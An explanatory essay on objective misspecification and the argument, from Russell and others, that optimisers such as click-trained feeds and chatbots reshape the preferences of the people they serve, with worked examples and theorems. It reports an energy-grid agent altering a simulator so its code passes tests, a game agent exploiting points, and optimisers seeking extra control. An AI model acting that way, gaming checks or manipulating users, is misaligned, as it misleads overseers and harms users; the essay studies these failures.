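# Objective misspecification and the argument that optimisers influence human preferences

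## Background: objectives, optimisers and human preferences

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the objective that designers give a computer system and what the people it serves want. For example, a video service may want to please its viewers but build its software to maximise clicks. Viewers usually click on what they enjoy, but when they don't, the software still favours whatever gets the most clicks. One possible consequence of such a mismatch is that the system influences people's preferences. If its score depends on how people behave, it can raise that score by finding what they already want, but also by changing them so that they want whatever scores well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument prominent in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, with social media feeds as his main example. The argument also applies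 to chatbots, which companies train partly on human approval.

### Objectives, policies and horizons

A simple example is a feed that shows one user one item per visit. The software picks an item from a large stock, and the user either clicks on it or scrolls past. The designers count a click as 1 and a scroll as 0, and this number is the reward. The total reward is the feed's objective, the quantity the designers build or train the system to maximise. Clicks are a proxy objective here, a measurable stand-in for something much harder to measure, such as whether the user is glad to have seen the item.

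A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. For example, a policy might show everybody the most popular item of the day, or show football to anyone who clicked on football yesterday. An optimiser is whatever selects behaviour because it scores well on the objective. It can be the training process that produced the system, or the running system itself if, like a chess program, it searches through possible actions before each choice. So a feed's behaviour will lean towards clicks if training kept the policies that got more of them, even if the feed contains nothing like a plan to get clicks.

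Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that work by trial and reward. The feed starts with an arbitrary policy, shows items and records the clicks. The training process then adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations, and this repeats over many visits. Nobody tells the system which item was the right one. Quanta Magazine recounted in 2020 how a neural network trained this way astonished researchers in the early 2010s by learning Atari video games from scratch. It developed its own tricks, guided only by a reward such as the game score.

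In symbols, the optimiser looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where r₁ is the reward at the first visit, r₂ the reward at the second, and E an average over everything that is left to chance. H is the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count. (Many systems have no sharp cut-off and instead give later rewards a smaller weight.)

The horizon can change which item the optimiser chooses. Suppose that the user clicks on any stand-alone clip with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first episode of an unfamiliar serial with probability only 0.3, but if she does, she will click on each later episode with probability 0.9. With a horizon of one visit, the clip gives more expected clicks, 0.5 against 0.3. With a horizon of five visits, showing clips throughout gives 2.5 expected clicks, while starting with the serial and switching to clips if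 she ignores it gives 0.3 + 0.3 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 4 × 0.5 = 2.78. The objective counts only clicks in both cases, but over five visits the total also depends on how the first item affects the user's later behaviour.

### Training on clicks and training on ratings

Recommender systems, the software behind feeds, learn from two kinds of signal. Schnabel (2020) distinguishes implicit signals, which the software collects passively by recording clicks, hovering or scrolling, from explicit ones such as ratings, which require some effort from the user. Implicit signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but users have little control over which of their actions count. Commercial systems still rely heavily on implicit signals. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) say in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that developers have widely abandoned systems that use stated ratings, because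 those systems were worse at predicting what users would do.

The simplest click-trained feed uses a model that takes in facts about a user and an item and predicts the probability of a click. Training compares that prediction with what the user did and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The feed then ranks items by predicted probability. Much of the data comes from other people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how systems combine signals like upvotes and watch time across many users to rank items for a different user. This kind of system considers only the user's immediate response to an item. Developers who want to optimise for a whole session or month can add reinforcement learning.

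Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find that much of the research literature models recommendation as showing people the items they will most likely engage with, and conflates these with the items they find most rewarding. This assumption also helps to justify recommender systems. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that the usual account, in which a recommender estimates preferences in order to find good items, justifies such systems by the welfare they produce, measured by satisfied preferences. They argue that recommenders lack a coherent foundation of this sort.

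Chatbot developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. The proxy objective is the raters' approval, so a false statement that a rater cannot check does not lower an answer's rating.

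To get from ratings to a reward, developers need some assumption about how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where U is the utility of the option to that person and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With β = 1, an answer that is one unit better than its rival wins about 73% of comparisons. The formula makes room for slips, but only for random ones. Psychologists have documented plenty of errors that run in one direction, such as the effect of how a question is framed. If raters reliably favour confident prose over correct prose, a reward model fitted in this way will record confidence as something people value.

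The formula also treats U as fixed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes it as a widely recognised problem that current methods for tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as the same for everyone and unchanging over time.

### What "preference" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation: someone prefers X to Y. However, writers use the term for different things, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls it "unconscionably vague". For example, a user might click on ten clips in a row about a celebrity quarrel at midnight, feeling a strong pull towards each next one, and then say at breakfast that she would rather have slept.

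A user's clicks are choices, and economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices "revealed preferences", an approach that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Its great advantage is that choices are observable, but people don't always choose well. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People may also be misinformed or addicted, or may never have seen the option they would have liked best.

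A user who clicks ten times in her feed at midnight may say at breakfast that she wishes she hadn't. The pull she felt at midnight is a desire. What she says at breakfast is closer to a considered judgement, which philosophers often define as the preference a person would have after calm, thorough deliberation with all the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that there is no easy way to find out what those idealised preferences would be. Nor does the considered judgement automatically outrank the desire. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so the authority of calm reflection itself rests on a further preference. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes, are called meta-preferences. A feed trained only on clicks records the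 user's ten clicks but not her desire, her considered judgement or her meta-preferences.

A change of belief can look exactly like a change of preference. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may switch brands when she stops believing it, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that much apparent preference change, including addiction and fashion, reflects stable tastes under changing information, prices and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that this may not explain, in which a child's favourite activities give way to other pleasures with age. Information can also affect people without giving them a reason. A documentary about a shipwreck may leave a viewer with a dread of sailing that is far out of proportion to what he learned about the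 risk.

If a user stops clicking on videos about a diet supplement, she may have learned that it does not work, or she may have stopped caring about her weight. The click log looks the same in both cases, so it helps to have a term that covers both. A person's preference state is everything about her at a given time that determines how she evaluates outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. The standard formalism for reinforcement learning has a single fixed reward function R. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a system's actions can alter θ. The same event can then be good according to θ and bad according to a later θ′.

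Under a wide definition, teaching someone a fact changes her preference state, as does frightening or hooking her. Showing that a change happened therefore doesn't show that it is objectionable. Often there is also no settled preference for a feed to alter. Users seldom know the available items well enough to have one, as *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) observes, so their preferences form partly through using the recommender.

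### From King Midas to the standard model

The worry about badly chosen objectives is much older than computers. In the Greek legend, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he wished for, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied this worry to learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By the end of the 1950s, a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that machines can escape their makers' effective control without malice and for no mysterious reason. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped it. A machine that had learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen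 rules might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

Wiener blames an incomplete statement of the purpose and a machine too fast for anyone to correct in time. The machine does not change what its owner wants in any of these examples. The factory owner still wants money, so he knows that something has gone wrong. Wiener comes closest to the later argument in an aside on slavery, where he supposes that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master instead of obeying his wishes.

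Russell turned Wiener's warning into a criticism of how the whole field of AI defines success. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine objectives, and the machine counts as more intelligent the better its behaviour is likely to serve them. Other fields use the same approach. Control theorists minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise an expected loss. Russell thinks the model is a mistake despite its achievements, because people are very unlikely to write down their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. A more capable machine then produces worse results because it pursues the flawed objective more effectively. His main present-day example is the feed that maximises clicks. He proposes instead that machines should pursue people's own objectives, remain uncertain about what those are, and treat human behaviour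 as evidence about them.

### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned one

A trained system can end up with the wrong goal even when its objective is correctly specified. Suppose the designers of the feed found a perfect measure, which is whether the user is glad, a month later, of the time she spent, and that the gladdest users during training happened to be the ones who saw long videos. The feed might then learn a policy of showing long videos, and keep showing them to schoolchildren who find them boring. The designers gave the right objective, but the system learned a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and often discuss it under the heading of inner alignment.

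Rohin Shah, in a newsletter summary of *Human Compatible*, disagreed with the book over this distinction. He thought it gives the impression that, with one person and one machine, safety only requires optimising the right objective, whereas systems produced by a learning process can also go wrong on the inner side. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. More varied training data might stop the feed from favouring long videos, but it would not fix a feed whose objective is clicks.

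One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a perfect score on the stated objective would be good for the people concerned. If not, the objective is misspecified, and better learning only brings the system closer to the bad result. The argument about influence on preferences is of this kind. It assumes only that a feed or chatbot does very well at what its training rewarded, not that it malfunctions or has a hidden goal.

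## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Every objective leaves something out, often with little harm. A feed optimised for clicks ignores nearly everything its users care about, yet plenty of them are glad to have it. Whether an omission matters depends on what the optimiser does to the omitted things. Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. The argument that optimisers influence human preferences starts from this claim, because those preferences can be among the omitted variables.

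### Four goods and twelve units

Suppose that a town has twelve units of resources to share among roads, parks, clinics and schools, and that the residents' utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts:

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ln x₄, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 12.

With a logarithm, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and having almost none of a good makes U very low. The best plan is three units of each good, which gives U = 4 ln 3, or about 4.4.

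Now suppose the town hands its budget to software that maximises only ln x₁ + ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the resources given to roads and parks. At the start, roads and parks have one unit each, and clinics and schools have five each. The software moves resources a little at a time.

| Units of each counted good | Units of each omitted good | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 |
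| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 3.55 | −1.06 |
| 5.99 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −5.63 |
| 5.999 | 0.001 | 3.58 | −10.23 |

At first the score and the residents' utility rise together, so anyone who judged the software by its early record would approve of it. By the third row, utility is back where it started, although the score has kept rising. After that, each step greatly reduces utility and barely raises the score. The last step in the table adds about 0.003 to the score and lowers the residents' utility by 4.6. The score can never exceed 2 ln 6, about 3.58, while utility falls towards minus infinity. This can happen without any hostility to clinics, because moving their resources into roads raises the score.

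### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and a human's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

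If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. For any chosen level u, the main theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up below u. The first is that the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Under these conditions, utility falls below u for every proxy that is continuous, rises with the attributes it counts, and omits at least one attribute, and for every method of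 optimising it.

The town meets both conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of an amount, because a logarithm has no lower bound. It would fail the compactness condition if utility were the plain sum of the four amounts. Residents would then value each unit of anything equally, however much they already had. Every split would give a utility of 12, so the software could do no harm by shifting resources. The result therefore relies on trade-offs getting worse as they go further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this as "sensitivity", (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained by using a little more of the shared resource on attribute i. Under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

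A guaranteed minimum of each good weakens the result considerably. If the law requires at least one unit of each, the software stops at five units each of roads and parks and one each of clinics and schools, and utility is 3.22 instead of 4.39. With a minimum of two units, utility is 4.16. The loss can vanish if the omitted goods don't compete with the counted ones. For example, if clinics and schools have their own six units that the software cannot touch, it can only even out roads and parks, which raises utility. The omitted goods may even gain, as when better roads get patients to the clinic sooner. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete objective ends in disaster, because the danger depends on how far the omitted goods can fall and whether they share a limited resource with the counted ones.

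In a feed, that resource is the user's attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the recommender optimises this proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The loss is fairly mild in this example. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute, while the proxy's optimum gives a utility of about 14.1, with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others.

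It might seem safer to give the system a modest target than something to maximise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's claim is less obvious in that case, but finds a version of the problem there too. Suppose that a factory system should keep output v at 15 widgets, with reward −(v − 15)². In a world with random disturbances, its expected reward is

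E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary good management can bring the average to 15, but the system can still score higher by pushing the variance towards zero, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The post extends this argument to a takeover of the world, which would require a far more capable system and an objective that doesn't penalise the effort involved. But the equation does show that a modest target can still give an optimiser a reason to seek unusual amounts of control.

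### Two remedies within the model

One remedy is to make the objective refer to the full state of the world. The robot still improves only J attributes, but it must keep all the others unchanged. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. Suppose the town starts with one, five, four and two units, which gives a utility of 3.69. If the software can rearrange only the first two goods, it ends with three, three, four and two, and utility rises to 4.28. This is safe, but it falls short of the best plan. It is also hard to do in practice, because someone has to make the robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has fully listed, and the original problem was also an incomplete list.

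The other remedy is repeated updating. At regular intervals the human looks at the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a vast amount of something omitted for a tiny gain in its score before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that reduces omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the proxy. The human puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy, lets the robot run for a short while, and looks again. If the town starts with one unit each of roads and parks and five units of each of the other two attributes, the human puts roads and parks in the proxy and stops the robot when they reach three units each.

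The two remedies work best together. In each round, the human names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. If four goods start at one, five, four and two units, the first round evens out the first two and the second round evens out the last two, which gives the best possible plan. In general, this procedure converges on the best state.

Updating the objective, however, requires the human to know which attributes matter most at each moment. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and it must not hinder them from changing its objective.

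### How much a designer would have to specify

Designers might avoid these problems by starting with a much better objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information that would take. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance, then the machine learns how its environment works and picks the policy that scores best.

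They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is V₀, the best expected value that an uninformed policy can achieve. For example, a humanoid robot that runs an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is V̄, the best expected value from an arbitrary reward, which they take to be near zero, with σ̄ measuring how much the results vary. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is much worse than the untrained one, since it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ and V₀, so the danger comes from great competence rather than incompetence.

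If a fixed objective is to stay above the threshold, their theorem requires that

I ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The term I is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about what the designer wants. The term d is a measure of distance between two probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The term p is the highest chance a capable machine has of bringing about any particular outcome. Because the machine may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, it needs a list of about 1/p alternatives. For a software agent in a business, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes of information for each outcome and a list of millions or billions of outcomes.

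The theorem's bound depends heavily on these magnitudes. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a million, it comes to about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than developers already collect in human ratings. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than this, or particular outcomes much harder to reach. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Human preferences have more structure, since somebody who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. An extension of the theorem groups outcomes into clusters of equal value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave subtler kinds of generalisation to future work.

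Their point about repairs doesn't depend on the exact bound. They imagine an agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer can rule out both tricks once someone has spotted them, but no one can list all such tricks in advance.

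Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy that contains very little information can lead to better results than V₀ if the machine optimises it only weakly. The town's software would have done well if it had stopped at three units each. However, a machine restrained in this way also forgoes whatever good a stronger optimiser could have done. Their theorems don't establish what happens when designers keep updating the objective, or when a system stops learning before its release, as many do.

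### Incomplete contracts

People have long had the same difficulty in giving instructions to one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misspecified objective with what economists and lawyers call an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, which no real contract does. For example, an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete but leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

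The reasons contracts are incomplete apply quite well to machines. Nobody can think of every contingency, and drafting is costly. Courts cannot verify some things the parties care about, much as engineers cannot turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. One of their examples is a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game with points as the reward. It learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

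Economists also have a version of the four-goods problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of an agent's tasks, strongly rewarding those tasks may lead the agent to neglect the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Like Goldilocks' Law, this result supports putting weaker pressure on an incomplete measure. In another example, a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and they start to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The mechanics neglect honest diagnosis, which they aren't paid for, and also increase demand for their work by changing what customers believe.

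Even so, incomplete contracts usually work. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. She walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded on the same terms would knock it over. The worker knows that the law and local custom add implied terms to her contract, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that machines will need a similar ability to work out what a community would condemn, and to count it as a penalty. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not work, because the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies that matter more than the vase.

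### Would an intelligent machine understand what people mean?

The worker avoids the vase because she understands what her employer meant, and one might expect an intelligent machine to do the same. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued along these lines in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He considers the usual scare stories self-refuting. Engineers don't design a car only for speed, he says; they also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. In his view, a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all other effects would be unintelligent, because avoiding such idiocies is "what intelligence consists of".

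Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as people would wish. Such a machine would pose no problem, but there is no method for building it. Engineers only have methods for building an optimiser and giving it an objective. Adding goals doesn't help much, because any number of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and a list with a thousand terms could still lack a million others. Russell said that nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

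Pinker also trusts engineers to test a system thoroughly before they give it control. Russell answered with Intel's Pentium chip, which went through billions of test calculations and still reached the market with a fault in its arithmetic circuitry. Testing a machine's effects on the whole world would be much harder. The two men disagree less about the overall risk. Russell doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, partly because he expects early warnings, and Pinker allowed that he may have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers.

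Pinker's objection is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same conversation, that the ability to achieve a goal is separate from what the goal is. He uses this claim to explain why he doesn't expect intelligent machines to want power, but it also implies that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. A feed may accurately predict that a user will regret the next ten videos, but the prediction won't change what it shows if the reward counts only clicks. Present-day chatbots can usually explain why nobody wants the vase broken, so they largely have the understanding Pinker expected, but developers still have to make the system's behaviour depend on it.

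### Can people correct objectives as faults appear?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a more practical objection in an online debate with Russell in September 2019. He agreed that no one can foresee all the consequences of an objective. He said people therefore need to be able to change objectives, and that only incompetent designers would build a powerful machine without a way to change its objective. Societies already correct people with education and companies with laws, and he argued that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

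Russell took the Facebook example as support for his view. The company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. It changed course because the objective was wrong, and it was lucky to be able to. He gave fossil-fuel companies as a case where correction had failed. They pursued profit, anticipated global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against measures that would have limited it. LeCun saw failures like these as problems of law and economics, not of AI in particular.

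The theorem about updating partly supports LeCun, since it shows that a series of incomplete objectives can succeed where a single fixed one fails. But it also requires people to react faster than the system changes the world. According to an essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), this would not be difficult, because progress in AI was slow and would leave plenty of time for feedback. Progress has since been much faster. People must also be able to see what they are losing. In the debate, Russell contrasted air pollution, which a government can measure and tax, with the manipulation of people's preferences and beliefs, where the harm is very hard to assess.

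## The argument that an optimiser will change the people it serves

The software that ran the town's budget could raise its score only by moving resources around, and the residents wanted the same things throughout. But a feed's score depends on what its users do, so the score can also rise because the users have changed.

Russell makes this point in a short passage of *Human Compatible*, which the blog Philosophies of Life quotes at length. He considers a feed designed to maximise clicks. In his account, the feed does better by changing the user's preferences, so that her clicks become easier to predict, than by showing her what she already likes to click on. It can then give her items that she will probably click on, which brings in more money. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that it is hard to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably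 click on. The algorithm therefore learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. He doesn't think the algorithms are particularly intelligent, but he thinks they matter because they directly influence billions of people.

### Five premises and an example

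The passage moves quickly from a feed that maximises clicks to a changed user. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's score depends on how people respond to it.
2. The system's actions can change how people respond later.
3. The system can bring about some preference state that yields a higher score than it could get from the person as she is, even after the cost of changing her.
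4. The process that selects the system's behaviour counts later gains as well as immediate ones.
5. That process is strong enough to find behaviour that produces the change.

If all five are true, the system will end up changing the people it serves. Nobody at the company has to intend this.

Suppose a feed shows a user varied items and she clicks on 10% of them. It could instead show her videos about restoring old tractors. She clicks on only 6% of these at first, but twenty in a row turn her into a fan, and from then on she clicks on 15%. The feed loses 20 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.8 clicks over the first twenty videos. It then gains 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 clicks on each later video, so it makes up the loss after 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 more videos.

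| Items shown | Expected clicks, varied items | Expected clicks, tractor videos |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 148.2 |

An optimiser that maximises clicks across a hundred items will select the tractor videos, whether or not the user is glad to have become a fan.

### What would make each premise false

The first premise is true of almost any system that developers train on clicks, watch time or ratings, though not of a chess program, whose score depends only on the board. The premise still holds if developers replace clicks with a better measure of satisfaction, because a user's report that she is satisfied is also a response, which the system may be able to change.

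The second premise would be false if people's responses were fixed, or if they changed only for reasons outside the system's control. This is hard to believe as a general claim, because advertising, teaching and therapy all change how people respond to things. But the premise is so broad that it also covers people who merely learn what is available. Russell's passage is about a change in what people want, which is probably harder to bring about. The tractor fan could be an example of either.

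Premise 3 is more demanding than it looks, because it compares the changed user with the best the feed could do for the user as she is. Suppose the feed gets better at matching varied items to her existing tastes, so that she clicks on 14% of them instead of 10%. Showing her the twenty tractor videos now loses 1.6 clicks, and each later item gains only 0.01, so the feed needs 160 more items to make up the loss. If she clicked on 15% of the varied items, the feed would never make up the loss. A feed that still has much to learn about its users' present tastes may therefore gain more from learning them than from changing them. This gives good reason to doubt that the feeds Russell had in mind in 2019 were changing preferences on a large scale, even if the argument is sound in principle.

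The fourth premise is about the horizon. With a horizon of 36 items or fewer, the tractor videos don't beat the varied ones, and a feed that counts only the next click has no reason to show them (although some other kinds of influence pay off at once). One might conclude that only feeds trained by reinforcement learning satisfy this premise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Micah Carroll wrote with Russell and three others, explains why this is too quick. In 2016 YouTube's recommender made one choice at a time, but it ranked videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. The length of a session depends on what the user and the system do after the current video. Suppose that a company repeats the following steps:

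1. It trains a model to predict session length for each possible recommendation.
2. It always shows the item with the highest prediction.
3. It collects data on how long the resulting sessions last.
4. It retrains the model on those data and starts again.

This loop is a form of policy improvement, a basic method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best policy for the entire session. The system's effective horizon is then closer to the period the metric covers than to a single step. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder items for diversity, all of which could weaken the effect.

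Training may never find a strategy that would work, so premise 5 can be false even if the other premises are true. Suppose the feed experiments by replacing one varied item in ten, at random, with a tractor video. It will record that people click on tractor videos less often, and training will make them rarer. The chance of twenty in a row is one in 10²⁰, so the feed will almost never produce a fan. But if the company compares two complete feeds, one with varied items and one with tractor videos, over a hundred items per user, the average difference is 3.2 clicks, and a few dozen users in each group would usually be enough to reveal it. So the premise depends as much on what the training process tries as on how clever the resulting system is. A weak effect that would be invisible in one person's history may also be clear in the data of a million people, which supports Russell's view that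 fairly simple algorithms could be enough.

### More predictable, more extreme or easier to satisfy

Russell concludes in the passage that users become more predictable and therefore more extreme. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that if developers straightforwardly optimise a system to satisfy people's future preferences, it will influence those preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The five premises support only the more general conclusion.

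Predictability often helps a feed. If a user would click on three items in ten, but nobody can tell in advance which three, the feed gets 0.3 clicks per item. If her taste followed a clear pattern, the feed could show her only the items she would click on and get nearly one click per item. However, a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable, and she is useless to the feed. The tractor fan has become easier to satisfy but harder to predict. Guessing that she would not click used to be right 90% of the time on varied items, and is now right only 85% of the time on tractor videos.

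Showing that a feed makes its users more predictable does not show that it makes them more extreme without a further assumption. A person who cares only about tractors may be as predictable as a committed partisan, so a feed could make its users more predictable without affecting their politics. It would favour extreme views only if these were among the more profitable preferences it could produce. Extreme views might also make a user harder to satisfy, for instance if she started to reject everything from outside a small circle of sources.

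Russell has stated the claim with different degrees of confidence. In his written testimony from July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he based the part about predictability on theoretical analysis and simulations, and the part about extreme views on common sense. He expected more polarisation as a result, even though the algorithms are politically neutral. He also said that researchers could not run large-scale experiments to test this, because social media companies are secretive and don't engage with them in good faith. Five months later, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), he dropped most of these qualifications. He called recommender systems an early example of the King Midas problem, and wrote that they learn to manipulate people and polarise societies in trying to maximise clicks or engagement. The more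 cautious version is easier to defend. Simulations can show that a feed would gain from making users predictable if users behaved as the simulation assumes, but common sense is weak evidence about which views a real feed would favour.

### A model in which preferences can change

The standard model for reinforcement learning, with its single fixed reward function, is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and the reward function R. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes R depend on the person's preference state θ. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

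M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Θ is the set of preference states the person could be in. The rule T now gives the joint probability of the next state and the next preference state, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). In the tractor example, s is the number of tractor videos the user has seen in a row, θ records whether she is a fan, the action a is the choice of item, and R_θ is the probability that she clicks.

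Because different preference states can disagree about the same event, someone has to decide whose evaluation counts at each step. A feed that adds up clicks as they happen uses the evaluation of the person as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to the horizon H.

To call a change influence, one needs something to compare it with. The paper uses the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preference state would have developed if the system had always done nothing. Call that policy π_noop. Another policy π influences the person if

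P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

which means that it changes the probabilities of the different paths her preferences could take. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every optimal policy. The word "every" is important. With a horizon of exactly 36 items, tractor videos and varied items do equally well, so one of the best policies leaves the user as she was and there is no influence incentive. With 37 items there is one, if showing varied items counts as doing nothing.

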